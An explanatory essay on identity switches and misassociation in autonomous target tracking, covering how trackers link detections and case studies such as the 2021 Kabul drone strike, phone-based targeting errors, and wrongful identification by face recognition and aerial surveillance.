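# Identity Switches in Autonomous Tracking: When the Object Followed Is No Longer the Target a Human Authorized

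## What a person authorizes when approving a tracked target

Target tracking means following moving objects over time with cameras, radar or other sensors, so that people and weapons can refer to, watch or attack a particular object. A tracking system keeps a running record, called a track, for each supposed object and gives each track a number. In an identity switch, the pairing of numbers and objects changes. Either a number moves from one object to another (an identity transfer), or an object loses its number and later receives a new one (a track break). Such errors are a nuisance in a traffic survey, but in a military operation they can redirect surveillance or a strike, because an operator gives permission for one particular object and the system records that permission under a track number.

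Suppose an operator is watching drone video of two white pickup trucks of the same model driving along a road, with A in front of B. The tracking software has drawn a box around each truck, numbered 41 for A and 42 for B. Twenty minutes ago, the operator saw men load a mortar into A and cover it with a tarpaulin. Nobody has any reason to attack B. The operator authorizes a strike on 41. Both trucks then pass under a wide bridge, out of the camera's sight for a few seconds. A slows down and B overtakes it, so B comes out first, roughly where the software had predicted A would be. The software now labels B as 41, so the authorization to strike 41 refers to the wrong truck, even though its wording hasn't changed.

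The trucks are invented, but researchers who work on drone video know the error well. In *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking*, Chou, Bui and colleagues (2026) introduce their subject with a picture of two cars, numbered 2 and 9. A conventional tracker follows the cars correctly up to a bridge but matches them wrongly on the far side.

### What the software stores

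Most current video trackers detect objects in each frame and then link the detections from one frame to the next. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection as a rectangle around the object, together with a confidence score and an appearance feature. A score of 0.97 beside a box means that the detector has very probably found a vehicle there. It is easy to misread as identity confidence, which is a separate measure of whether this is the same vehicle as a minute ago. A display may not show identity confidence at all.

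An appearance feature is a numerical summary of how an object looks, which a neural network computes from the pixels inside the rectangle. In the tracker that Chou and colleagues built, it consists of 64 numbers. Training teaches the network to produce similar summaries for two pictures of the same vehicle and different summaries for different vehicles, so software can compare two sightings by comparing their numbers. This works less well on small or half-hidden vehicles. When a bridge covers part of a truck, the rectangle includes some of the bridge, so the summary describes a mix of truck and bridge.

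Yang and colleagues define a track as "a set of merged detection results that are determined as the same object". A track is therefore a chain of past decisions that one sighting and the next show the same object. The tracker makes these decisions through data association, which calculates the best-fitting pairing of new detections with existing tracks. If one decision is wrong, the track keeps its number but describes a different object from then on.

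When a tracked object disappears, the software keeps the track for a while, extrapolating the object's motion and waiting for a detection that fits. Chou and colleagues set their tracker to delete a track after 30 consecutive missed frames, about one second of video at 30 frames per second. In one of their examples, a vehicle hidden for 50 frames got a new track number when it reappeared. A longer wait would preserve more tracks, but the predicted position becomes less certain with every missed frame, so the software is more likely to match the track to truck B.

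Chou and colleagues ran five established trackers on two stock videos, each showing three vehicles passing under a bridge. In 15 of the 30 passages the track broke, meaning that the vehicle lost its original number. They explain that the vehicle often reappeared too far from its predicted position, so the software treated it as new. Two clips chosen to showcase a sixth tracker can't establish an error rate, but they do suggest that breaks are more common than swaps like the one in the two-truck case.

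An identity transfer is worse than a track break because the number 41 stays on the screen, attached to a white pickup moving down the road, whereas a break removes the number and gives the operator a reason to look again. Chou and colleagues made a similar judgment for engineering reasons. They tuned their tracker to treat a wrong match between similar neighboring vehicles as worse than a missed one, since later steps can repair a miss. A break can still lead to the same error, because a person or a program has to decide which of the new numbers belongs to the original truck, and that decision can transfer the authorization to B.

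### What the operator meant

The operator meant the truck with the mortar in it. The system uses a stand-in for that truck, and each kind of stand-in can end up referring to a different vehicle in its own way. A track number applies to whichever detections data association assigns to it, and those may come from another vehicle. Coordinates are right for one moment, but then the truck drives off and another may stop in the same place. A camera or a weapon may instead have a lock, which is a continuing hold on one object in its own view. If the lock works by comparing the scene with a stored image patch, two white pickups in the scene match the patch equally well.

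Armed forces give fixed targets more durable names than mobile ones. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (the edition before the May 2026 revision) describes a system of unique identifiers for facilities, equipment and individuals, but states that standard identifiers are usually not feasible for mobile targets. It calls for each theater command to set up its own procedure for naming mobile targets, and warns that confusion over identifiers can lead to targeting errors.

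The pickups' paint is only part of the problem. The mortar is under a tarpaulin, so the reason for attacking A comes from its past and can't be seen in the current image. Only the track connects the truck the operator watched twenty minutes ago to a truck in the image now. When the track number moves to B, it wrongly links B to A's history, including a mortar that B never carried.

### Right kind, wrong truck

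This can happen even when the software classifies every object correctly. A classification error is a mistake about what kind of thing an object is, as when a detector labels a bus as a truck or an operator mistakes a length of drainpipe for a mortar. A misassociation is a wrong match between an object and a track, a description, an identity signal or a weapon's lock. Either can occur without the other. If the mortar was really a drainpipe, the system may follow truck A without error and the strike will still be a mistake, even though it hits the truck the operator chose. At the bridge, the software correctly classifies both trucks as trucks, but the strike hits truck B because of a misassociation.

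The experiments by Chou and colleagues happen to isolate the second kind of error. Their main comparison covered six trackers on 20 sequences of drone video. All six used the same detector, which had only one category, "vehicle", so no tracker could confuse one type of vehicle with another. Each tracker still produced between 139 and 941 identity switches, counting both transfers and breaks. Because the detector was the same, that spread comes from how the trackers linked detections.

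Getting better at recognizing kinds of objects may even make a system worse at telling individual objects apart. Chou and colleagues explain that a detector trained only to find vehicles tends to give them all similar internal summaries, because the differences between cars don't help it find cars. They had to add a second training signal, based on each vehicle's identity, to get summaries that separated them. A military buyer who hears that a system recognizes trucks with 99 percent accuracy therefore learns very little about whether it can tell one truck from another at the bridge.

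### Four places where the link can fail

The operator's decision and the explosion are connected by more matches than the one at the bridge. The first is made when a person or a program connects some piece of intelligence (a description, a phone signal, a number plate) to one box on the screen. If an informant was talking about B and an analyst put the note on A, the system will follow the wrong target to the end, even if it tracks perfectly.

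The system then tracks the object frame by frame, making a new association decision many times a second for as long as the operation lasts. Bridges, trees, passing lorries and two similar vehicles driving close together all create gaps in the track.

The track may then have to pass from one system to another, such as from the first drone to a second with more fuel. *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* (2026) presents a method for camera networks in which each camera stores its neighbors' recent tracks, compares them with its own and takes over an identity where they match. According to the U.S. Air Force, military command posts do something comparable over data links, exchanging an object's type, identification and location. Two white pickups thirty meters apart are the same type, and a modest error in location is enough to make the receiving system pick the wrong one.

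The weapon's own lock comes last. A missile or an attack drone may carry a camera that has to find the truck again from a new angle and track it through the final approach. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone that waits in the air before diving, could pursue a selected target even after losing their data connection, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. If the lock shifts to B after the connection is lost, the operator cannot intervene, even if they see it happen.

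Small failure rates add up along such a chain. If each of the four links held 98 times in 100 (an invented figure), independently of the others, the authorization would reach the right truck about 92 times in 100. In practice the links are unlikely to be independent, because two trucks that look alike make every link more likely to fail.

### Approving an attack and supervising one

A human "in the loop" approves each attack before it happens, while a human "on the loop" supervises a system that can choose and attack targets by itself, and may stop it. Just Security matches these phrases, roughly, to two categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons need no further input once activated, but the operator can override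 them, according to the wording quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The same hardware can serve in either role. Anduril's Altius drone can fly a whole mission on its own, but the company says an operator makes the final decision to attack.

American policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials often speak as if it did. Such a requirement would help less than it seems to in the case of the two trucks, because the operator was in the loop. Before the attack, the operator approved a truck that somebody had examined, but that approval came before the bridge. A supervisor on the loop has more time to intervene, in principle up to the moment of impact, but has to notice that something has changed.

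The definitions do not address the problem either. The 2012 version of the directive, which the Department of Defense has since replaced, required designers to ensure that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it would not choose and attack a target that no authorized operator had previously selected. A weapon whose lock has moved from A to B attacks such a target, though its records list A throughout. The current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, as quoted in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), covers one "intended to only engage" what an operator selected, so a weapon that hits B by mistake is still semi-autonomous.

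When a person approves a group rather than a single target, the approval is tied even less closely to particular objects. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and it is also unclear how the drones could tell those tanks from others nearby.

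### Find, fix, track, target, engage

U.S. Air Force doctrine sets out six steps for handling a target that turns up too late for the day's plan: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the find step, a sensor detects something that may deserve attention, here a pickup and some men with a heavy tube. To fix it, analysts turn more sensors on it, establish that it is worth attacking and work out its exact position. Tracking means keeping it under continuous observation. In the target step, staff check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the likely harm to bystanders, choose a weapon and obtain approval. Engaging means sending the order to whoever operates the weapon, and assessing means looking at the result.

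The Air Force notes that the target step can be the longest of the six because so many requirements have to be satisfied. The truck keeps driving during that time. Tracking is meant to ensure that what the analysts established in the fix step is still true of the object the weapon hits in the engage step.

Under the doctrine, staff who lose a track may have to repeat the fix step and possibly the find step. This sensible remedy deals with track breaks, provided somebody acts on them. But an identity transfer leaves an unbroken line on the screen, so nothing prompts anyone to repeat those steps.

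Later checks might still catch the error, depending on what they test. The Air Force distinguishes three levels of combat identification: whether a track or entity is friend, foe or neutral, what type of platform it is, and what it seems to intend. None of these establishes whether it is the same object as before. The engage step includes confirming that the target is hostile, but if the crew reads that from the label on track 41, the label was carried over from A. NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, comes closer to checking for a switch. Before attacking a target from an approved list, operators must obtain positive identification, which means determining that the object in front of them is the one that went through validation. Sari calls this element individuation and counts it as part of the legal duty to verify a target. NATO lists visual recognition as one way to do this, but at the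 far side of the bridge it would identify either truck as a white pickup of the right model.

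## Matching a description, phone or number plate to the right object

Before any tracking starts, a person or a program has to match the intelligence about a target to one object in view. A good match proves less when more objects fit the description. Suppose an informant describes a white sedan of a certain model, and 20 such cars are driving in the area, one of which is the target. An analyst who picks a car that fits the description perfectly has a 1 in 20 chance of having the right one. A sharper camera doesn't improve those odds, because it only confirms the color and model. If there is an even chance that the target is sitting in a garage and none of the 20 cars is the right one, the odds fall to 1 in 40.

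Further evidence can raise the odds that the car is the target, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. A 1 in 20 chance is odds of 1 to 19. Each new observation multiplies those odds by the probability of seeing it if the car is the target, divided by the probability of seeing it if the car is not. If 60 percent of attackers and 30 percent of ordinary drivers would pick up a bag during a morning, seeing this happen doubles the odds to 2 to 19, or roughly a 1 in 10 chance. Five independent observations of that strength would raise the chance from 1 in 20 to about 63 percent. Reaching 95 percent would require observations that, together, are 361 times as likely if the car is the target as if it is not.

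Keeping a car in view does not change the chance that it is the right car. If that chance was 1 in 20 when tracking began, it is still 1 in 20 after eight hours of flawless tracking, unless there is other evidence.

### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a U.S. drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed the military command for the region, described the intelligence behind the strike in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, the team had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Some of them conflicted.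 The intelligence repeatedly mentioned a white Corolla, and the strongest lead was a compound that ISIS-K planners were believed to be using.

As many as six drones watched the compound that morning. At 8:52 a white Corolla pulled up, two men got out, and a man at the compound gave them a bag. The drones followed the car until 4:53 p.m., when a missile struck it in a courtyard about three kilometers from the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a California-based aid group. The missile killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children.

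*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation, which The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. The table compares the analysts' interpretations, as reported in those pages and McKenzie's briefing, with what reporters and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* later described.

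| What the drones showed | How analysts read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A man at the compound hands over a bag | A link to the ISIS-K plot | Ahmadi collecting a laptop for his boss |
| An "erratic route" around the city | An attempt to evade surveillance | Errands, and lifts for colleagues |
| Men load containers into the trunk | Explosives | Most likely water for Ahmadi's home |
| A man approaches the car in the courtyard | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin, a former U.S. military contractor |

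The tracking itself seems to have worked. A reporter asked McKenzie whether the team had followed the wrong Corolla from the beginning, rather than mistaking one vehicle for another. McKenzie replied that they had selected the car because of how it moved at a known location of interest and had kept track of it throughout the day. The team had matched the wrong car at the start and then tracked it continuously for eight hours, so there was no identity switch to detect.

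McKenzie told the same briefing that the intelligence was wrong "on this particular white Toyota Corolla". Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* quotes Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who led the later review, as seeing no reason to question the intelligence. Said thought the error was probably in correlating it with a specific house and car. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) reports Said as saying that the military never tracked the Corolla it should have picked up.

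Later events fit Said's account better. Rockets fired from about 200 meters away from the supposed ISIS-K compound hit the airport the next day, and Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota, according to Khan. This suggests that the description in the intelligence reports may have been correct but matched a different vehicle, though it doesn't prove that the launch vehicle was the car in those reports.

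The drones may even have been watching the wrong house. A New York Times account carried by the NZ Herald found that the compound was most likely the home of Ahmadi's boss, and a senior military official said that analysts were considering whether the real safe house was next door. McKenzie maintained that the location was definitely associated with ISIS-K. If the house was the wrong one, Ahmadi's stop there had no value as evidence, and the stop was nearly all that distinguished his white Corolla from many others. The Intercept describes the Corolla as the most common vehicle on Afghan roads, and Just Security adds that it often features in threat reports from Kabul.

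### How eight hours of following made it worse

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of Said's classified report, blames execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret new evidence as supporting it. In terms of the odds above, the analysts treated events that are common among innocent drivers as though they were rare. Carrying water, for example, is an ordinary errand in a city with an unreliable supply. The observations also weren't independent, because each one made the next look more sinister.

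The first mistaken match led the team to make a second. Late in the morning, as men unloaded bags and jugs from Ahmadi's Corolla, the team received a report that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. The report may well have been accurate, but it was about somebody else. The team linked it to Ahmadi's car, where it seemed to corroborate the first match.

The men unloaded the jugs at the aid group's office, a stop that could have suggested this was the wrong car. The commanders didn't know whose office it was, though a longer watch might have revealed it. McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike" and also said that the team had no time to develop a pattern of life, meaning a picture of someone's routine over an extended period. Both statements can be true, because the team had plenty of time to watch the car but not enough to find out who was driving it.

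Following Ahmadi also used up resources. McKenzie said that the military tracked many other people that day, but none as closely, because it lacked the means. Toward the end, the risk of losing track of him became a reason to shoot. One person interviewed for Central Command's investigation said that new intelligence indicated the attack would be delayed until the next day, but that personnel were worried about losing the target.

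Mistaking water for explosives was a classification error that followed from wrongly matching the intelligence to the car, and then reinforced that mistake. Missing the children was a separate failure, because a correct match would not have made them easier to see. CBS News reported that video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but that nobody noticed in real time. Khan writes that a CIA drone also observed children moments before impact.

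Said found no violation of law. He recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing during operations and a review of how teams check for civilians. Just Security reports that he also proposed red-teaming, in which some people are assigned to argue against the prevailing assessment. Said described the strike as unique. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies the drone program, told The Intercept that such incidents almost always result from how intelligence is assessed. One strike can't show how common wrong first matches are, and most strikes take place where reporters can't reconstruct the target's day from security camera footage.

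### A phone in someone else's pocket

Tracking a phone should avoid the problem of several cars fitting the same description, because each SIM card and each handset carries its own identifying number. An agency can locate the device through the phone network or with a receiver on an aircraft. Analysts then look for a person or vehicle at that position in the drone's video.

Tracking a person by phone requires matching the person to a number, the number to a device, and the device to whoever is carrying it. A unique number makes only the second match reliable. If a man lends his phone to his brother, the number stays the same and the phone's location is still accurate, perhaps to within a meter, but the aircraft goes after the brother.

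A strike in Takhar province in northern Afghanistan is one of the few cases that outsiders have examined in detail. On 2 September 2010, American aircraft attacked an election convoy and killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander, and nine others. The intended target was Muhammad Amin, whom the military described as a Taliban shadow deputy governor. *The Takhar Attack* (2011), Kate Clark's investigation for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, found that the analysts behind the strike had followed a network of phone contacts and come to believe that Amin was using one of the phones and had adopted Amanullah's name as an alias. Amanullah was a different person, well known in Kabul, and the researcher Michael Semple later interviewed Amin in Pakistan. American special forces officers told Clark that they had been tracking the phones rather than the name. The military maintained that it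 had killed the right man.

In this case, the phone was apparently with its usual owner, and the error was linking it to Amin. Phones also change hands. Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald, in *The NSA's Secret Role in the U.S. Assassination Program* (2014), quoted a former drone operator who said that some targets swapped SIM cards or passed phones to others to avoid being tracked, and that strikes had killed the wrong people as a result. A spokesperson for the White House's National Security Council replied that the United States did not base its assessments on a single piece of information.

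Yuval Abraham reported similar accounts from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in *Lavender* (2024), an investigation of targeting in Gaza. The officers described software that scored residents as suspected militants, partly from phone data, and said it sometimes marked people who had received a phone from a militant. The Israeli military denied using an artificial intelligence system to identify militants. It said its information systems were tools for analysts, who had to verify each target independently.

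Both replies rely on other sources of information, which is the right remedy if those sources help show who has the phone now. For example, an analyst might recognize the voice on a live call. Last month's call records don't help with this, because they come from the same device and would look the same whoever was holding it today.

No public data show how often such errors occur. According to a leaked document cited by The Intercept, nearly nine in ten people killed by airstrikes during five months of one American operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. But that count would include anyone killed near a correctly identified target, so it isn't a misidentification rate.

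### When the right person is not on the list

Police and security agencies face the same matching problem across cameras that don't share a view. A man walks out of one camera's view, and ten minutes later several men walk into another's. Re-identification software searches the other cameras' images for the same person or vehicle. It computes an appearance feature for the first image (the query), compares it with the features of stored images from the other cameras (the gallery), and ranks the gallery images by similarity. Operators can narrow the list by travel time, since a pedestrian can't cover five kilometers in ten minutes. The right person ranks lower when the light or camera angle differs, or when he has taken off his jacket.

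Matching software always ranks someone first, even when the right person isn't in the gallery. Researchers usually report rank-1 accuracy, the share of queries for which the first result is correct, and standard tests include a correct match for every query. If a man leaves by a side street with no camera, he isn't in the gallery, and software that scored 95 percent on such a test will still rank someone else first.

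The usual solution is a similarity threshold below which the software reports no match. How well this works depends on how many photographs are searched. If the threshold wrongly admits one stranger in 100,000 and police search a million photographs, about ten strangers will pass. If the culprit's photograph is not among them, every candidate is wrong, but all of them will look rather like the culprit because the software selected them for their resemblance.

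New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face-recognition search. They were looking for a delivery man who had exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan that February. The software compared an image from security video with stored photographs and returned six candidates, The New York Times reported in August 2025. Police put a picture of Williams in a photo lineup, and the woman picked it out. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and phone data placed him about 12 miles away at the time. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

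The police department said it never makes an arrest on a face match alone. In this case it also had a witness's identification, but that was weaker evidence than it looked. The software had searched for a face resembling the one on the video, and police then asked the witness whether that face resembled the man she had seen, so an innocent lookalike would do well on both tests. Height and phone location were better checks because the search hadn't selected for either.

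A plate number that is unique within one state may also exist in another, so matching the number alone can identify the wrong vehicle. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered Brittney Gilliam and four girls out of their car at gunpoint because its plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana. The officers could have seen from the type of vehicle that it was not the stolen one.

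A correct plate match may be weak evidence that the driver committed a crime. In September 2025, a police sergeant in Columbine Valley, Colorado, gave Chrisanna Elser a summons for stealing a package in the neighboring town of Bow Mar. Elser had driven through Bow Mar around the time of the theft, and plate-reading cameras had correctly identified the truck. The police had matched the truck to a thief seen on a doorbell camera. Elser used footage from the truck's own cameras to show that it hadn't stopped at the house, and the department withdrew the summons.

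### Following dots over Baltimore

From May to October 2020, Baltimore's police tested a program in which aircraft photographed much of the city once a second during daylight. People and vehicles appeared as dots, with no visible face, clothing, vehicle color or plate, according to iNFOnews' *Baltimore Police releases report on aerial surveillance test*. Analysts started from a crime scene and followed a dot forward or backward in time until it passed a street camera or a plate reader, which could supply an identity. Unlike the Kabul team, which matched a description to a car before following it, Baltimore's analysts made the match only after following the dot. If they lost the right dot in traffic and followed another, they could end up identifying a stranger, even if the plate was read correctly.

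RAND's *Preliminary Findings from the Aerial Investigation Research Pilot* (2021) gives the main published results. The program produced evidence on only 10 percent of the crimes it was meant to help solve: homicides, nonfatal shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. It flew only by day, started with a single plane and never used the planned third. Among cases that police hadn't solved within a day, those with aerial evidence had a clearance rate 7 percentage points higher than similar cases without it. RAND estimated that the program may have helped solve 11 additional crimes, and drew no conclusion about its overall effectiveness. These figures don't measure how often analysts followed the wrong person or vehicle.

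The agreement that set up the program described tracking people and vehicles to and from crime scenes. New York University's Policing Project, commissioned under the agreement to audit the program, found that police went further. In *Brief of the Policing Project as Amicus Curiae*, Friedman, Heydari and Isaacs (2020) told a federal appeals court about "supplemental requests" that police lawyers approved after the flights began. Under these requests, analysts watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked people who came and went. Another report covered three days of a vehicle's movements, including eleven stops and the driver's encounters with other people.

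In those cases the analysts may have followed exactly the people they meant to follow. Human decisions, rather than a tracker's error, had extended the surveillance from people at a crime scene to people connected with a suspect. The result for a visitor to the mother's house was much the same as after an identity transfer, because a program approved for tracking other people had tracked them.

Tracking a vehicle over several days also created more chances for a wrong match. The planes didn't fly at night, so somebody had to decide which of Tuesday's dots was the vehicle followed on Monday. Friedman and colleagues explain that analysts used ground cameras to find starting points for such tracks. A three-day record was therefore several tracks joined together, each with its own first match.

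In June 2021, the full appeals court ruled that the program violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches because it let police draw conclusions from the whole of people's movements (EPIC, *4th Circuit Rules That Baltimore Warrantless Aerial Surveillance Program Violates Fourth Amendment*, 2021). That objection would apply even if the analysts had never mistaken one dot for another.

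## How a tracker decides that two sightings are the same object

Analysts in Baltimore worked from photographs taken a second apart and had to decide which dot in each new photograph was the vehicle they were following. Tracking software makes the same decision for every object in view, usually much more often. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) gives about 30 times a second as an example for a drone. Most updates follow the same general steps. The software predicts where each tracked object should be, discards detections too far from the prediction, scores the remaining pairs of objects and detections, picks the best overall set of pairs, and updates its list of tracks.

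### Prediction and gating

Most trackers predict each object's position with a Kalman filter, which stores estimates of the object's position and velocity and how uncertain they are. The simplest version assumes that velocity stays constant. The filter moves the estimated position forward at that velocity and increases the uncertainty, because any error in velocity makes the position error grow over time. If a truck's estimated speed is accurate to within 1 meter per second, three seconds hidden under a bridge add about 3 meters of uncertainty. *ARC-SORT* (Adari, 2026) describes a tracker for sports video that runs three motion models side by side (constant speed, constant acceleration and a steady turn) and adds uncertainty when their predictions differ.

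The next step, gating, removes detections that are implausibly far from a prediction. A gap of 5 meters means little if the prediction is only good to within 10 meters, and a lot if it is good to within 1, so the software divides the gap by the expected error. Along a single road, the normalized squared distance is

$$d^2 = \frac{(z-\hat{z})^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $z$ is the detected position, $\hat{z}$ is the predicted position and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gap between them, which combines the uncertainty of the prediction with the sensor's error. In two or three dimensions the formula becomes $d^2 = y^{\top}S^{-1}y$, where the vector $y$ holds the gap in each direction and the matrix $S$ replaces $\sigma^2$. Engineers call $d^2$ the squared Mahalanobis distance.

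A detection passes the gate if $d^2$ is below a threshold. In one dimension, a threshold of 6.63 keeps 99 percent of correct detections. With a standard deviation of 3 meters, the gate accepts everything within 7.7 meters of the prediction. The 99 percent figure holds only if real errors follow the bell curve that the filter assumes. If a driver brakes hard under the bridge, the car may come out beyond the gate, and the software then discards the correct detection before comparing it with anything.

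This can be a problem for objects that move erratically. Adari compared several uses of the same uncertainty estimate on identical sports footage. A hard gate made tracking worse at every threshold tried. It worked better to enlarge each player's search area gradually as the uncertainty grew, but a larger search area also includes more wrong objects.

### Scoring and assignment

The software then scores how well each surviving pair of track and detection matches. The score combines motion, measured by the normalized distance or the overlap between the predicted and detected rectangles, with appearance, measured by comparing the track's stored appearance feature with the new one. Adari adds the two with fixed weights, but counts appearance only where the enlarged rectangles overlap, so resemblance alone cannot produce a match. Two white pickups of the same model get almost the same appearance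 scores, so the software has to tell them apart by motion.

Matching the pair with the lowest mismatch score first can lead to a worse total. Suppose track 1 scores 1 with detection X and 2 with detection Y, while track 2 scores 2 with X and 9 with Y. Matching track 1 with X leaves track 2 with Y, for a total of 10. The other pairing totals only 4. Trackers therefore look for the lowest total, assuming that each object produces at most one detection and each detection comes from at most one object. They can't try every possibility in a busy scene, since 20 tracks and 20 detections allow about 2.4 quintillion pairings.

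The Hungarian method, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the pairing of tracks and detections with the lowest total mismatch without trying every pairing. It uses a grid of mismatch scores with a row for each track and a column for each detection. Subtracting the same amount from every score in a row doesn't change which pairing has the lowest total, because every complete pairing uses exactly one entry from that row. The same is true of columns. The method subtracts the smallest score in each row from that row, which turns the rows (1, 2) and (2, 9) into (0, 1) and (0, 7). Doing the same for each column gives (0, 0) and (0, 6). A complete pairing made up of zeros must have the lowest total, and here that is track 1 with detection Y and track 2 with detection X. If the zeros don't allow a complete pairing, the method covers them all with as few lines through rows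 and columns as possible. It subtracts the smallest uncovered score from every uncovered entry, adds it wherever two lines cross, and looks for a complete pairing again.

Because the method minimizes the total, each track's match depends on all the others. A third vehicle entering the picture can change which truck gets number 41, even if neither truck has done anything unusual.

Many trackers run the assignment several times per frame. The tracker from Chou and colleagues first matches confident detections to confirmed tracks, using motion and appearance together. In a later round, it uses overlap alone to match low-confidence detections to tracks that have just lost their object. This can preserve the track of a truck half hidden by a tree, but it also means the software stops checking appearance when the object is hardest to see.

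After the assignment, the filter moves each matched track's position part of the way from the prediction to the detection. If the detection is confident, the tracker by Chou and colleagues also stores its appearance feature in the track's memory, replacing the oldest one if the memory is full. Each confident detection left without a match starts a tentative track. The software confirms a tentative track after several matches in a row, but deletes it if it misses a match before then. It keeps a confirmed track that has no match for a set number of frames.

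### How the two trucks swap numbers

All of these steps can work as designed and still produce an identity transfer. Suppose the two white pickups are again A, track 41, and B, track 42, but this time B is ahead of A and in the next lane. Both disappear under the bridge. When they come out, the filter predicts A at 0 meters and B at 6 meters along the road, each with a standard deviation of 3 meters. But A sped up and B slowed down under the bridge, so A emerges at 5 meters and B at 1 meter. The table gives the normalized squared distance for each possible match.

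| Track | Detection at 5 m (really A) | Detection at 1 m (really B) |
|---|---|---|
| 41, predicted at 0 m | 25/9 | 1/9 |
| 42, predicted at 6 m | 1/9 | 25/9 |

All four values are below 6.63, so the gate removes none of them. The values for the correct pairing total 50/9, about 5.6, and those for the swapped pairing total 2/9, about 0.2. The software picks the swapped pairing because its total is lower, and the authorization to strike 41 now applies to truck B.

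A method that calculates probabilities would favor the swap too. Assume that each truck produces one detection, that there are no false detections, and that both pairings were equally likely beforehand. If errors follow a bell curve, a pairing with total cost $C$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-C/2}$, so

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{-25/9}}{e^{-25/9}+e^{-1/9}} \approx 0.065$$

The correct pairing gets a probability of about 6.5 percent and the swap 93.5 percent. These probabilities depend on the standard deviation the filter assumes in its motion model. With the trucks in the same places, the correct pairing would get 34 percent at 6 meters and about 0.25 percent at 2 meters. At 1.5 meters, the gate would reject both correct matches and leave only the swap. Understating the motion model's error therefore makes the tracker favor the wrong pairing more strongly.

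With the original 3 meters, appearance would have to favor the correct pairing by more than 14 to 1 to outweigh the motion evidence. Other sensors can sometimes provide better evidence. *A Hybrid Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filter With Amplitude For Tracking Fluctuating Targets* (2022) reports a test in which a filter that used only positions swapped two targets after their paths crossed. Filters that also used the strength of the returned signal kept the targets apart if they knew or estimated how far each target's signal stood out from the noise. A filter that used signal strength but scored any given strength the same for both targets also swapped them.

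Methods that commit to a single pairing systematically tend to produce swaps like this one. Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues explain in *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (2023) that such methods push the estimates of close targets apart. In a simple case with two stationary targets, the software always assigns the higher of two measurements to the upper target. Their formula implies that even two targets at practically the same point will appear, on average, about 1.1 standard deviations of measurement noise apart. When targets cross paths, their estimated tracks tend to "bounce" instead of crossing, as in the example, where the trucks passed each other but their tracks kept the old order.

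The swap also becomes harder to detect with time. The filter corrects the velocity of track 41 to fit truck B, so its next predictions will be accurate for B. If the tracker keeps a limited appearance memory, images of B gradually replace those of A, and the tracker will later compare B with images of B and accept it as the right truck.

### Averaging over the possible matches

Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) calculates the probability of every allowed pairing instead of committing to one. As *State Estimation* (2026) explains, it then updates each track with an average of the candidate detections, weighted by those probabilities. For track 41, the average is 93.5 percent of 1 meter plus 6.5 percent of 5 meters, or 1.26 meters. The filter also records more uncertainty than it would after a firm match. But track 41 still follows truck B, because the probabilities come from the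 same mistaken motion model.

JPDA considers all the tracks together because, as *PKF* (2024) points out, the software could match several tracks to the same object if it handled each track separately.

Averaging causes a different problem for objects that travel close together. If both pairings were equally likely, the average for each track would be 3 meters, halfway between the trucks, where there is no truck. Kropfreiter and colleagues use the term coalescence for this effect, in which the tracks of neighboring targets merge until nobody can tell them apart. When the trucks separate again, the tracks contain little information about which number belongs to which truck. Under particular modeling assumptions, *Multiple target tracking based on sets of trajectories* (2016) gives an extreme example in which the positions of two targets are known but both ways of labeling them are equally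 likely. An operator would then see two accurately placed markers but could not tell from their numbers which target was which.

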